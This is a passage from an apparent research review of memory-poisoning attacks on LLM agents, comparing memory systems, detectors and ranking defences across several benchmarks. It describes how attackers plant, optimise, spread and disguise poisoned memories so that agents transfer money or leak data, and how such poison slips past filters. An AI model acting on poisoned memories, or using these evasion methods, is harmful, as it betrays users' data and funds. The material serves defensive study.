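Vendors do have some reason to protect users. OpenAI fixed the weakness that let attackers use planted memories to send out ChatGPT conversations, and Microsoft reports that it keeps adding protections to Copilot. But Anderson also explains why competition may not reward them for it. When buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, they won't pay extra for quality, and sellers of good products drop out. Memory security is hard for buyers to judge, since many assistants with a RAG memory give users no way to inspect what is stored. Someone trying two assistants would soon notice if one kept forgetting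 its own suggestions, but would probably not discover that the other gave a user's financial details to an attacker in 85% of tests.

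## Are the more useful memory systems easier to poison?

If usefulness and exploitability always rise together, ranking memory systems by usefulness should give much the same order as ranking them by how often attacks succeed. If good design can separate the two, some systems should be both useful and hard to exploit. If the added risk from more useful memory depends on the agent's work, the order should change with the tasks researchers use to measure usefulness. MPBench can't test these predictions because it compared only two agents and did not report how useful either was. MemoryDojo compared five memory systems and measured both usefulness and attack success.

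### Five systems and one poisoned tool result

Yang and colleagues built 155 task sequences from AgentDojo. In 93 of them, the agent stays in one of the benchmark's four domains. In another 31, it moves among all four. The last 31 also mix the four domains, but the agent starts with a memory full of ordinary conversations.

The attacker makes a single addition to a tool result, usually during the first task. In each domain the attacker has a fixed goal, such as getting the agent to transfer $10 to a particular account or recommend a particular hotel. The researchers check the agent's tool calls and final answers in every later task for signs of that goal.

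The researchers also tried a stronger attack, in which another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, rewrote the poison for each memory system. They gave it a description of the system and the results of practice runs in a separate simulated environment. They then chose the rewritten version that reached the largest number of later tasks in the practice runs without making the agent fail too many of its ordinary tasks.

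The table gives the single-domain results with GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent's model, before and after this optimisation.

| Memory system | Retrieval rate | Acted on when retrieved | Later-task reach | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8% → 93.4% | 23.4% → 47.1% | 21.0% → 44.0% | 72.3% → 60.7% |
| Memora | 86.2% → 92.8% | 23.7% → 32.1% | 20.4% → 29.8% | 65.7% → 74.2% |
| Letta | 64.9% → 72.2% | 23.6% → 64.1% | 15.3% → 46.3% | 69.5% → 53.7% |
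| Mem0 | 56.7% → 71.7% | 13.9% → 29.3% | 7.9% → 21.0% | 76.7% → 71.8% |
| Graphiti | 33.4% → 30.6% | 23.2% → 30.4% | 7.8% → 9.3% | 80.5% → 81.4% |

Optimising the attack raised later-task reach for every system, but by very different amounts. It tripled reach for Letta, which went from third highest to highest, and added less than two points for Graphiti. A ranking based on a weak attack can therefore be a poor guide to what a determined attacker would achieve.

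Poison also spread within the memories. An agent that retrieves poison may write it down again at the end of the session, so a later search can find a copy even if it misses the original. Depending on the system, 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved poison retrieved at least one copy before optimisation, and 37% to 63% did afterwards. Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries with the same instruction may make it look like an established requirement.

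### Why some systems return poison more often

Four of the five systems stored some version of the poison in nearly every run. The fifth, Mem0, stored the unoptimised version in 61% of runs, probably because the model that extracts its facts often left the poison out. Most of the other differences in retrieval come from what each system returns when the agent searches it.

A-MEM saves each session as a note that can keep much of the original text. Its search returns only five notes, including linked ones, but a single note can contain the attacker's full wording. Memora can also return the attacker's wording, because it links facts to the original episodes. In one run, its search returned 12 facts and seven linked episodes, one of which contained the poison.

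Graphiti also stores the original text, but its search returns only ten relations from the graph. An instruction addressed to the agent is presumably hard to express as a relation.

Letta loads its core section into every session, so poison stored there is loaded even when it doesn't resemble the user's request. In the mixed-domain sequences, reach fell in the other four systems as more tasks followed the poisoned one. In Letta, it stayed at about 15%, even after more than 30 tasks.

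Returning original text probably also helps with honest recall, because extraction can drop a detail that the user asks about later. One design choice could therefore plausibly make a memory both more useful and easier to poison. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in attack success across ten models and three simple storage formats. Attacks succeeded 67.9% of the time when the memory kept intact chunks of text, 63.1% with layered summaries and 56.6% with separate facts.

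The poison's reach also depends on the models used. Yang and colleagues optimised the poison against GPT-5.6-Luna, then reused it with three other models, changing both the agent's model and the one that processes its memories. Graphiti had the lowest reach with all four models, between 0.3% and 9.3%. Letta's reach ranged from 4.9% with GPT-5.4-mini to 46.3% with GPT-5.6-Luna. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta returned poison for every later task, but the agent acted on it only 15% of the time. An attacker who optimised the poison against one of the other three models might do better than these figures suggest.

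### Recall and later-task reach

The best test of the three predictions comes from the 31 sequences that start with a full memory. Before the first task, the researchers fed each memory system a history from LongMemEval. These histories average 48 sessions and about 500 messages. Each sequence ends with a LongMemEval question, and a system's memory utility is the share of these questions it answers correctly.

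| Memory system | Memory utility | Later-task reach | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 76.86% | 4.66% | On the frontier |
| Memora | 75.00% | 5.32% | Dominated by A-MEM |
| Graphiti | 70.16% | 1.54% | On the frontier |
| Letta | 65.22% | 0.00% | On the frontier |
| Mem0 | 64.41% | 2.58% | Dominated by Letta and Graphiti |

The two systems with the best recall are also the two that are easiest to poison, as the strict view predicts. Spearman's rank correlation measures how far the two orders agree, from −1 for exactly opposite orders to +1 for identical ones. With n systems, and with d as the difference between a system's two ranks, it is

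ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Mem0 ranks fifth for recall and third for reach, a difference of 2. Each of the other systems' two ranks differ by 1. The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/120 = +0.6.

That is weak evidence because it comes from only five systems. Of the 120 possible ways to order them, 21 give a correlation of at least +0.6, so chance alone would produce a result this high about one time in six. The scores are also imprecise. Each system gave about 120 answers, but to only 31 different questions, so A-MEM's two-point lead over Memora could easily be luck, and so could Letta's lead over Mem0. But reversing both of those gaps would raise the correlation to +0.9, so the noise may be hiding a stronger relationship.

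Going from Letta to Graphiti adds 4.9 points of memory utility and 1.5 points of attacker reach, and going from Graphiti to A-MEM adds another 6.7 and 3.1. These increases shouldn't count as extra evidence for the strict view, because any frontier with more than one design has to rise like this. A design that was both more useful and safer would dominate the others. The dominated systems are more informative. A developer who replaced Mem0 with Graphiti would gain about six points of recall and also lower the attacker's reach, at least on these tests.

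All of these recall scores come from runs with poison in the memory. Poison can worsen recall, and a fair measure of usefulness would exclude that effect. Yang and colleagues plot the scores from clean runs but don't give the numbers. They report that poisoning lowered memory utility for A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0, and had no significant effect on Letta or Memora. On clean scores, A-MEM would probably stay ahead of Memora, but Mem0 might overtake Letta. If that were the only change in the order, the correlation would rise to +0.8.

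### Task completion points the other way

Measuring usefulness by completed tasks reverses the result. In the single-domain runs, the rank correlation between tasks completed and later-task reach was −0.7 before optimisation and −0.9 after. Graphiti both times completed the most tasks and had the lowest reach. Only 5 of the 120 possible rankings give a correlation of −0.9 or lower, so chance is a less likely explanation here.

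At face value this is good evidence that design can separate usefulness from exploitability. But the poison may itself have lowered the number of tasks completed, since an agent that stops to carry out the attacker's request can spoil the user's. The effect of optimisation fits this explanation:

| Memory system | Change in later-task reach | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Letta | +31.0 points | −15.8 points |
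| A-MEM | +23.0 points | −11.5 points |
| Mem0 | +13.1 points | −4.9 points |
| Memora | +9.4 points | +8.4 points |
| Graphiti | +1.6 points | +0.9 points |

The three systems whose reach rose most all completed fewer tasks, and the drop was larger where reach rose more. Successful attacks therefore probably caused some of the negative correlation by damaging task performance.

Task completion is also a poor measure of a memory's usefulness here, because most of these tasks don't require memory. In the runs that began with a full memory, attacks seldom succeeded, so they had less chance to spoil the tasks. In those runs, the correlation between tasks completed and reach was only +0.1, compared with +0.6 when recall was the measure of usefulness. It is reasonable to give the recall result more weight, but neither result is strong enough to decide between the views.

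### Honest memories compete with poison

A memory that becomes harder to poison as it fills with useful material would count against the strict view. MemoryDojo's mixed-domain sequences allow a comparison, because the researchers ran the same tasks with and without the 48 sessions of history.

| Memory system | Retrieval rate without history | Retrieval rate with history | Reach without history | Reach with history |
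|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% | 38.0% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Memora | 74.4% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| Letta | 55.7% | 7.9% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% | 19.4% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% | 5.3% | 2.7% | 1.5% |

The history hardly changed how often poison was written to the store. Instead, the search had more legitimate entries to return. Letta's results changed most, and Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories influence what it promotes to its core section.

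Even with a low success rate per task, the attack worked on at least one later task in 45% of Memora's runs and 31% of A-MEM's when the history was in place. Earlier entries did not always reduce the attack's reach. When the researchers delayed the optimised poison until halfway through a single-domain sequence, its reach fell from 46% to 7% on Letta but rose slightly on Mem0, from 21% to 25%.

A few relevant entries may matter more than many unrelated ones. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* tests the MINJA attack on a health-records agent, again aiming to swap one patient's file for another's. When the agent's memory started empty, the attack succeeded about 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B. When it started with six honest entries, two of them about the victim, the success rates fell to 6.7% and 0%.

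The protection weakened when the agent retrieved more entries for each question. The attacker also made four attempts to plant the poison in these runs, rather than two, but that increase alone had made little difference.

| Entries retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 10 | 38% | 27% |

The store held six honest entries and four from the attacker, so the highest setting may have returned all ten. The study also used one pair of patients and a search that compared the spelling of queries, which would favour honest questions containing the victim's ID number. It did not measure how useful the agent was at each setting. The results show that a few relevant memories can crowd out poison, but the percentages may not apply to a hospital's system.

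Crowding affects honest memories as well. Gao and colleagues tested Mem0 and MemGPT, the design behind Letta, with histories of 50, 200 and 500 records. Increasing the history from 50 to 500 records lowered attack success by 11 to 25 points, depending on the system and model, and lowered accuracy without an attack by 1 to 8 points. Attack success fell more than accuracy did, but attacks still succeeded 39–44% of the time with 500 records. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an optimised attack still succeeded 59–69% of the time against a store of 3,000 honest entries.

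These tests also cover a fixed set of facts, so they may understate the value of a large memory. Someone with 500 stored records can ask about many more things than someone with 50, even if each answer is slightly less reliable.

### Changing one setting at a time

The five systems in MemoryDojo differ in what they store, how they search and how much they return, so comparing them can't show which of these differences makes a memory useful or exploitable. A better experiment would change one write or retrieval setting in a single system, then measure how useful the memory is when it isn't under attack and how often attacks on it succeed.

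Zang, Cao and colleagues ran much of this experiment in *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (2026). They took 100 questions each from LongMemEval and LoCoMo and compared the agent's answers with and without poison in its memory. In four existing systems, they varied how many entries each search returned and switched off the system's own process for updating and reconciling memories.

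| Memory system | Correct answers without an attack, 1 entry → 7 entries | Attack success, 1 entry → 7 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 28.7% → 58.6% | 4.7% → 36.1% |
| Hindsight | 29.3% → 64.2% | 8.6% → 53.7% |
| LangMem | 28.7% → 61.3% | 9.4% → 52.6% |
| A-MEM | 24.6% → 52.7% | 12.2% → 47.8% |

Usefulness and attack success both rose in every system. Each extra point of usefulness came with 1.05 to 1.33 more points of attack success. This is the clearest support for the strict view so far, because the search ranks entries by relevance, and a well-targeted poisoned entry is as relevant as a true one.

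But the systems don't all face the same tradeoff. When Mem0 returned seven entries, it answered more questions correctly than Hindsight did with five (58.6% against 56.3%), and attacks on it succeeded less often (36.1% against 47.5%). A developer can adjust the balance between accuracy and resistance to attack by changing how many entries a system returns, or switch to a system with a better tradeoff.

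Switching the systems' own updating and reconciling back on changed the balance much more favourably. With searches returning five entries, the results were:

| Memory system | Correct answers without an attack, off → on | Attack success, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 53.3% → 54.1% | 32.6% → 17.6% |
| Hindsight | 56.3% → 52.4% | 47.5% → 29.3% |
| LangMem | 52.8% → 52.3% | 47.3% → 22.5% |
| A-MEM | 48.3% → 46.0% | 40.3% → 29.7% |

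For LangMem, attack success fell by 25 points and usefulness by half a point. With the process on, Mem0 was both the most useful of the four systems and the hardest to poison. But it had the worst recall of the five systems in MemoryDojo, which suggests that rankings of whole systems don't carry over well from one test to another.

Zang and colleagues describe these results as associations because the parts of an existing system affect one another. For tighter control, they built their own memory system and tested it with 11 models. In one experiment, they varied how much of each session the memory stored, giving priority to the parts that the agent's model judged most useful. When the memory stored 30–50% of each session, the agent answered roughly 20–42% of questions correctly, and the attack success rate generally stayed below 10%. When it stored everything, the attack success rate rose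 to 37–64%.

Storing information selectively therefore avoided much of the risk but made memory somewhat less useful. In a test with one model, storing half of each session gave 43–47% correct answers when a language model chose what to keep, but only 16% when the choice was random. This experiment did not test attackers who know about the selection and try to write poison that the model will rank highly.

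Changing the search method can improve both accuracy and resistance to poisoning. Gao and colleagues tested Mem0 with search by meaning alone and with search by both meaning and keywords. Search by meaning alone gave higher accuracy without an attack and lower attack success in all six combinations of model and history size. With 500 records, attacks succeeded about 21% of the time under search by meaning alone, roughly half the rate under the combined search. Perhaps keyword matching makes the system more likely to retrieve poison written for a particular request.

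The best number of entries to retrieve seems to depend on the task. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, accuracy without an attack levelled off once the agent retrieved a single entry, while attack success kept rising as it retrieved more. One entry was probably enough for most of their tasks, so each additional entry added risk for almost no benefit. Questions from LongMemEval and LoCoMo often need several pieces of evidence, and on those the agent kept improving up to seven entries. An assistant that looks up one preference at a time could therefore use a much safer setting than one that has to piece together a project's history.

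Neither experiment optimised the poison separately for each setting. In MemoryDojo, optimising the poison doubled its reach into later tasks in A-MEM and tripled it in Letta, so a setting that looks safe against a fixed attack may lose some of its advantage once attackers adapt to it. Repeating the experiments with poison optimised separately for each setting would show how much of the separation remains.

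## Can poison be recognised from its content?

Returning fewer entries makes a memory safer, but it withholds legitimate entries along with poisoned ones. A filter that recognised poison from its text would avoid that loss by rejecting only the poisoned entries as they arrived. A more useful memory would then be hardly any easier to exploit.

The three views disagree about whether a filter can recognise poison from its content. On the strict view it can't, because the total variation bound means a filter can barely tell poison from honest content once attackers write like honest sources. If the strict view is wrong, separating the two adds little burden, since a filter needs no labels and no confirmation from the user. If filters catch some kinds of poison but not others, the burden depends on which kinds could do real damage in a given agent's work.

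### Commands are easier to spot than false facts

Dash and colleagues ran four existing prompt-injection detectors on MPBench. The detectors range from PIGuard, a classifier with 86 million parameters, to PromptArmor, which uses a language model with 70 billion. Some of the attacks in MPBench have a strong signal: they issue a command or keep repeating a claim. Others have a weak signal and present a false fact or an invented past task as ordinary information. Dash and colleagues then retrained or adapted three of the detectors using examples of memory poisoning.

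| Detector | Strong-signal attacks caught | Weak-signal attacks caught | All attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.67% | 18.34% | 38.33% | 0.33% |
| DataFilter | 28.86% | 10.74% | 23.00% | 53.33% |
| CommandSans | 68.33% | 28.34% | 52.33% | 45.00% |
| PromptArmor | 84.44% | 42.50% | 67.67% | 1.00% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 48.33% | 46.66% | 47.67% | 5.33% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 72.78% | 43.33% | 61.00% | 8.67% |
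| PromptArmor, adapted | 74.45% | 42.34% | 61.60% | 2.67% |

PromptArmor was easily the best of the four as supplied, but it caught only 42.50% of the weak-signal attacks. Its overall detection rate of 67.67% depends on the mix of attacks in the test, about 60% of which had a strong signal. The weak-signal rate is more relevant for an attacker who expects a detector, because that attacker can avoid using commands.

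Retraining barely improved overall detection. It more than doubled the share of weak-signal attacks that PIGuard caught, but false alarms rose sixteenfold. If one input in a hundred contained a weak-signal attack, the original PIGuard would wrongly flag about two harmless inputs for each attack it caught, and the retrained version about eleven. All three retrained or adapted detectors caught between 42% and 47% of weak-signal attacks, which fits Dash and colleagues' view that the weakness is structural.

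Still, catching 42.50% of these attacks with 1% false alarms is much better than guessing, so the text must contain some clues. One likely clue is the attacker's goal. The published examples of weak-signal attacks include a policy that tells users to enter their passwords on an unfamiliar site, and a preference for skipping login checks. A detector can flag statements like these without knowing whether they are true. PromptArmor may also benefit from using the same language model, Llama 3.1 70B, that wrote the test cases.

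### Why a false statement can look normal

The false memories that Karunanidhi added to LongMemEval contain no such clues. They misstate ordinary facts about the user in ordinary sentences, yet they cut accuracy from 85% to 30%.

The memory system in that experiment, Aegis, screens each entry before storing it. It checks the entry's length and format, looks for secrets such as passwords and card numbers, and uses fixed rules to detect injected commands. It can then use a language model to classify entries from untrusted sources, and it rejects any that the model labels an attack with at least 80% confidence.

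Aegis refused none of the 360 false memories, so its true refusal rate for such memories is probably no more than about 1%. Later searches returned 15 entries per question, typically including all three false ones, and a false entry ranked first every time. In a separate run on unpoisoned conversations, Aegis refused 109 of 124,462 honest entries because it misclassified them as leaked credentials.

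A command to an AI model can be recognised by its form, since it tells the model to do something and may tell it to ignore earlier instructions. But a false statement has the same form as a true one, and the text doesn't contain the fact that would expose it, as with the number of playlists.

A model can sometimes recognise poison from general knowledge. It may know, for example, that a drug dose is dangerous or that a bank doesn't use a certain web address. But people need an agent's memory most for things the model could not already know, such as their preferences, their account details and their employer's internal rules. Content screening is therefore weakest on much of the information that makes memory valuable.

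With Claude Haiku 4.5 as its language model, Aegis caught 83.2% of 250 indirect injections. But 155 of its 208 detections came from its search for secrets, because those attacks happened to contain text that looked like credentials. The abstract pairs the 83.2% with a false-alarm rate of 1.5% on harmless sentences full of suspicious words, but that rate is for the version without the language model. The full version's rate was 3.5%.

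Haiku did better when Karunanidhi used it alone as a judge, catching 93.2% of the same injections and flagging none of 1,500 ordinary texts. This is good evidence that a filter can recognise many commands cheaply, as proponents of the separation view would hope. Karunanidhi tested only Aegis on the false memories, so these results don't show how Haiku alone would do on them.

The result reflects poorly on Aegis, which Karunanidhi also builds, so there is no obvious reason to suspect exaggeration. But the experiment tested only one filter on one set of false memories. The argument about truth and form is stronger than the experiment because it does not depend on how Aegis works.

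### Entries that are harmless on their own

An attacker can also spread the poison over several entries. One entry might say that a company has two servers, another might say that the newer server is faster, and a third might give an address for the newer server that actually belongs to the attacker. A filter that checks each entry separately may pass all three, but an agent that retrieves them together may send the company's data to the attacker.

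Gao and colleagues included such cases in their benchmark, along with single entries that are openly harmful and dormant entries that take effect only in a particular situation, such as preparing a monthly report. They tested several defences that act when the system writes to memory. The table shows average attack success across ten models.

| Kind of poison | No defence | Prompt Guard, an injection detector | Consistency check | Language model as judge |
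|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single harmful entry | 45.4% | 12.6% | 4.8% | 12.1% |
| Spread over several entries | 51.7% | 30.4% | 22.5% | 22.4% |
| Dormant entry | 76.7% | 35.1% | 27.8% | 19.2% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that write-time defences have a structural blind spot for both spread and dormant poison, but the evidence is stronger for spread poison. The language-model judge cut the success of spread attacks by only 57%, compared with 75% for dormant attacks and 73% for single harmful entries. This makes sense because a dormant instruction is fully visible in the text even before it has any effect, while the harm in spread poison comes from the combination of entries.

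To measure that combination, Gao and colleagues removed entries from what the agent retrieved and checked how much its answer changed. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the changes from removing each of two entries alone, and Δ₁₂ the change from removing both. The interaction is

Ω = Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂

Suppose a change of 1 means the attack fails completely. If the attack needs both entries, removing either one stops it, so Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If each entry independently contributes half the effect, Ω = 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. The measured average was 0.176, so the entries depended on each other to some extent. A filter that judges an entry on arrival can't account for this dependence if the attacker hasn't yet supplied the others.

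Spreading the poison across several entries also gives the attack more ways to fail. If a filter had an independent 20% chance of stopping each of three necessary entries, all three would get through only 51% of the time. The agent must then retrieve them together. In 38.59% of the cases where the poison was spread out, it got past the write-time defences but the agent did not retrieve every piece.

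Overall, these results are fairly encouraging for content screening. The judge lowered attack success from 62.6% to 17.8% over the full benchmark, while accuracy without an attack fell only from 94.4% to 93.8%. That seems hard to reconcile with Aegis refusing nothing. A likely explanation is that many of the attacks had to mention something suspicious. All three examples that illustrate the benchmark's categories contain the word "attacker", two in a web address and one in an email address. If the actual test cases are similar, they give a judge much clearer signs of an attack than the number of someone's playlists does. The consistency check may also use evidence beyond the new entry's own text.

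### Memory systems that choose what to keep

Some memory systems extract selected facts and rewrite them before storing them, which can act as a content filter even if it wasn't designed for security. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in a separate paper also called *MemPoison*. They compared a RAG memory, which stores content unchanged, with three systems that select and rewrite it. They adapted AgentPoison and MINJA to this setting and added a new attack designed with selection in mind.

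The table gives the range of attack success across a personal, a medical and a financial agent. An attack succeeded if the agent followed the poison when the user's query contained the attacker's trigger phrase.

| Attack | RAG, stored unchanged | A-MEM | LangMem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 43–72% | 6–31% | 0–2% | 0–2% |
| MINJA | 6–45% | 11–26% | 1–3% | 3–14% |
| New attack | 92–99% | 89–90% | 77–83% | 91–95% |

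LangMem and Mem0 stopped almost all AgentPoison attacks, but this protection largely disappeared when the attacker planned for it. The agents' accuracy on ordinary questions stayed close to normal under this adapted attack, so users would have had little reason to notice it.

Wang, Yang and colleagues then tried to catch the attack with a perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model rates as improbable. Moving from the loosest setting to the strictest cut the attack's success rate from 88% to 40%, but it also cut the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions from 86% to 71%. The strict view predicts this tradeoff, since unusual honest entries look much like unusual poison. Having another model paraphrase entries and queries cut AgentPoison's success rate to 0%, but the new attack still succeeded 77–89% of the time.

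A test on HERMES, an agent whose main language model decides what to store, gave a more hopeful result. The poison was a malicious medical recommendation presented as the user's preference. With Qwen3-max, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4o, the agent stored the poison every time. With Claude Opus 4.6, it stored the poison only 20% of the time, and the whole attack succeeded 12% of the time. The attack had succeeded 88% of the time when a separate memory system wrote the entries and the same Claude model only answered questions from them.

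Wang, Yang and colleagues credit Claude's safety training, which they think helps more when a model decides what to store than when it answers from what it has retrieved. General knowledge may also explain part of the result, because models' training covers a lot of medicine and gives them good reason to treat dangerous advice with caution. A false delivery address would be a harder test, because nothing in a model's training could show that the address was wrong.

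### Does poison have to resemble the user's questions?

The best case for content screening is that similarity search returns poison only when it is close to the user's query. In *MEMSAD*, Gowda (2026) treats that closeness as the warning sign, so screening does not have to spot commands or falsehoods.

MEMSAD keeps a history, Q, of recent queries. It converts a new entry, c, into a vector, E(c), and measures its similarity to each query in the history. The simplest version uses the highest similarity as the entry's score:

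s(c) = max over all q in Q of cos(E(c), E(q))

It also scores a sample of honest entries, which gives a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ. The filter rejects the new entry if

s(c) > μ + κσ

where κ is usually 2. The version that Gowda tested averages this maximum with the entry's mean similarity to all the queries.

The central theorem links detection to retrieval. Let R be the similarity that determines how highly an entry ranks, and let the detection score be D = g(R), where g always increases with R. By the chain rule,

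∇D = g′(R) ∇R

Because g′(R) is positive, the two gradients point in the same direction. A small change to the entry's vector that makes the entry harder to detect must also make it harder to retrieve.

In principle, MEMSAD could work against plain false facts. Karunanidhi's false memories borrowed the wording of the questions, so their similarity to the questions was 0.32 higher than that of the genuine evidence. MEMSAD might therefore catch poison that Aegis let through, even without knowing the correct facts. But Gowda tested it only on poison that used command-like language, which GPT-4o-mini could separate perfectly from honest entries just by reading it.

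Gowda also offers a guarantee. MEMSAD is supposed to detect the poison with certainty if the poison's similarity to the victim's query exceeds that of every honest reference entry by more than κσ + η, where η allows for error in setting the threshold. The proof requires the victim's query to be in the history already and to be reasonably typical of it. A malicious user who can add queries to the history could break that condition.

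The proof also assumes that the honest entry closest to the victim's query scores about as high as the rejection threshold, but it may score much lower. Suppose that most honest entries closely match some past query, so honest scores average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05. With κ = 2, the threshold is 0.80. Suppose also that the memory holds almost nothing on the subject of one past query, and the closest honest entry has a similarity to it of only 0.20. Poison with a similarity of 0.50 would rank first when the user asked again, because the gap of 0.30 is well above the required 0.10 plus a small η. The filter would still accept the poison, because 0.50 is below the threshold.

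This example does not contradict the theorem about gradients, but the theorem is less useful than it first appears. An entry only has to rank above competing entries for one query to be retrieved, whereas MEMSAD applies the same threshold to every subject. Poison can therefore be close enough to be retrieved but not close enough to reach the threshold for rejection.

Relevance also makes honest entries useful. An agent that saves conversations stores many of the user's own questions, so its honest entries may match past queries more closely than poison does. If so, the filter must either reject some honest entries or use a threshold high enough to let more poison through. Gowda's honest entries were 1,000 synthetic reminders, preferences, facts and similar items, which may have made them easier to tell apart from poison.

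Results were mixed even on these entries. In the main test, MEMSAD caught 40% of MINJA's entries and 20% of InjecMEM's, with no false alarms. These figures come from only 10 and 15 poisoned entries, respectively. MEMSAD caught all of AgentPoison's entries when the queries used to set the threshold included the attacker's trigger phrase, and none otherwise. A defender would not normally know that phrase.

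Setting the threshold with the wrong queries can also make the filter unusable. In another test, MEMSAD wrongly flagged 9–14% of honest entries when the queries used to set the threshold matched the subject of the user's real queries, 37% when only half did, and 95% when they were random. This could be a common problem, because new users have no query history and existing users may start a new job or develop a new interest.

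The theorem covers smooth changes to an entry's vector, but attackers change the entry's wording. Gowda acknowledges this limitation and reports that light rewording evaded detection 80–100% of the time without making the poison harder to retrieve. In a separate test, however, MEMSAD caught 80% of MINJA's reworded entries, so it is unclear how often rewording defeats detection.

MEMSAD and two other defences together caught every attack in the main test, but one of those defences was a watermark that the system adds to legitimate entries. A watermark is evidence of where an entry came from and doesn't depend on its content. Without the watermark, MEMSAD and the remaining defence could have caught at most 47% of MINJA's entries.

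### A test with matched true and false entries

None of these experiments compares true and false entries that are otherwise alike. A better test would copy each true entry and change only the disputed fact, so that both versions had nearly the same wording, length and similarity to the user's question. If a filter rejected the false versions no more often than the true ones, it would not be detecting falsehood from the text. With 360 pairs, matching the number of false memories in Karunanidhi's study, the test would probably detect a difference of ten percentage points in rejection rates.

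The researchers should run this test separately for private facts, public facts, advice that could cause harm, and changes to payment or login details. They should let attackers rewrite the false versions after seeing which ones the filter rejects, and measure how well the agent answers ordinary questions with the filter on. If filters failed in every category, that would strongly support the strict view. If they worked in every category without rejecting many true entries, designers could use a filter alone to make memory more useful without making agents easier to exploit. Existing results suggest a split, with filters doing well on harmful advice and close to chance on private facts.

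## Can a memory's origin, or agreement among memories, replace judging its content?

A false delivery address can read exactly like a true one, but it may have reached the agent by a different route, and other memories may contradict it. Origin and agreement are evidence from outside the entry's text, so the limit on content filters doesn't determine how well these two checks work. Origin helps if honest and poisoned entries tend to come from different sources, and agreement helps if the memory holds several honest entries on the same subject.

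### Ranking by similarity and origin

The mildest way to use origin is to keep every entry but rank those from trusted sources higher. Aegis, the memory system that accepted all 360 of Karunanidhi's false memories, does this by default. It gives each entry a trust value, τ, according to the channel it came through. The value is 0 for untrusted channels such as web pages and tool results, 0.7 for ordinary conversation with the user, and up to 1.0 for the system itself. A search then ranks entries by

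score = w_s × similarity + w_t × τ

The full formula has three more terms, including one for age, which cancel out when two entries are otherwise alike. Let p be the similarity of an untrusted poisoned entry to the user's question, and h the similarity of an honest entry from the user's own conversations. The poison ranks higher when w_s × p > w_s × h + 0.7 × w_t, which is the same as

p − h > 0.7 × w_t / w_s

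Aegis shipped with w_s = 0.60 and w_t = 0.15, so origin could outweigh a similarity gap of at most 0.105 / 0.60 = 0.175. The poison reused wording from the questions, and its similarity score was 0.32 higher than that of the genuine evidence, so it still ranked first for 87% of questions. Accuracy under attack was 31.7% with this ranking and 30.0% without it, a difference that chance easily explains.

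Karunanidhi then raised w_t to 0.35 and lowered w_s to 0.45, which widened the margin to 0.245 / 0.45, or about 0.544. The poison now ranked first for only 2% of questions, and accuracy rose to 47.5%.

However, the new weights lower every untrusted entry's score by 0.245 points relative to the user's conversations, and even a perfect similarity of 1 adds only 0.45. Each search returns 15 entries, so if 15 trusted entries have a similarity above 0.456, no untrusted entry can be returned, however relevant it is. A memory holding about 250 exchanges with one user will often have 15 such entries. In this test, the weights came close to banning untrusted entries, though poison still filled 8.8% of the places.

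### When the answer comes from an untrusted source

In that test, every untrusted entry was poisoned, so the trust value revealed which entries were false. Karunanidhi built two more collections to remove this advantage.

In the first, about 19% of the entries were honest but marked untrusted, and the usual 1.2% were poison, so about 94% of untrusted entries were honest. The higher weight still raised accuracy from 31.67% to 70.00%. But none of the honest untrusted entries contained an answer to the test questions, so excluding them removed clutter as well as poison, and the 70% is best read as an upper limit on the benefit.

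The second collection had no poison, but the entries that contained the answers were marked untrusted. Accuracy fell from 85.83% to 4.17% because the search returned none of them for any of the 120 questions. The agent at least failed safely, since it said in 96.2% of its replies that it didn't have the information.

This second collection is an extreme case, but the loss should scale with the share of evidence that comes through untrusted channels. Karunanidhi estimates that an agent with 10% of its evidence in untrusted entries would fail on about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer. An attacker could exploit this by sending genuine information through an untrusted channel. A cautious developer could accidentally cause the same loss by connecting the company's customer database and marking it untrusted.

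Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work well, although the experiment tried only two. There is good reason to expect this, because two untrusted entries lose the same number of points, so the one more similar to the question ranks higher at any weight. An attacker can copy the likely wording of a question, while an honest supplier writes an email without trying to match it. Any weight low enough to let in the supplier's email will therefore also let in the attacker's.

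The proposed alternative is to reserve places in the search results by origin. A search might give 12 of its 15 places to trusted entries and 3 to untrusted ones. Poisoned entries could then fill at most 3 places, however closely they matched the question, and trusted entries could not crowd out untrusted evidence entirely. Karunanidhi did not build or test this.

The existing results suggest that the number of places reserved for untrusted entries would matter a great deal. Without any defence, the three poisoned entries for each question took 3 of the 15 places, and accuracy was 30%. Reserving three places would let in just as much poison. Reserving one would let in less, but the attacker's entry would probably take that place ahead of any honest untrusted evidence.

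A system can also use a memory's origin outside the ranking. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses it when a group of agents writes a memory, retrieves it, moves it from a private store to a shared one, and reuses it in another agent. In one test, acting at all four points scored 88.4% on the paper's measure of successful defence, compared with 65.0% for filtering only at retrieval with the same risk scores. But the system updated each memory's trust level by checking the agents' answers against correct answers, which a deployed system wouldn't have.

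### How attackers can hide an entry's origin

All of this assumes that each entry's label is correct. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* describes three ways to launder an untrusted origin so that the content looks trustworthy:

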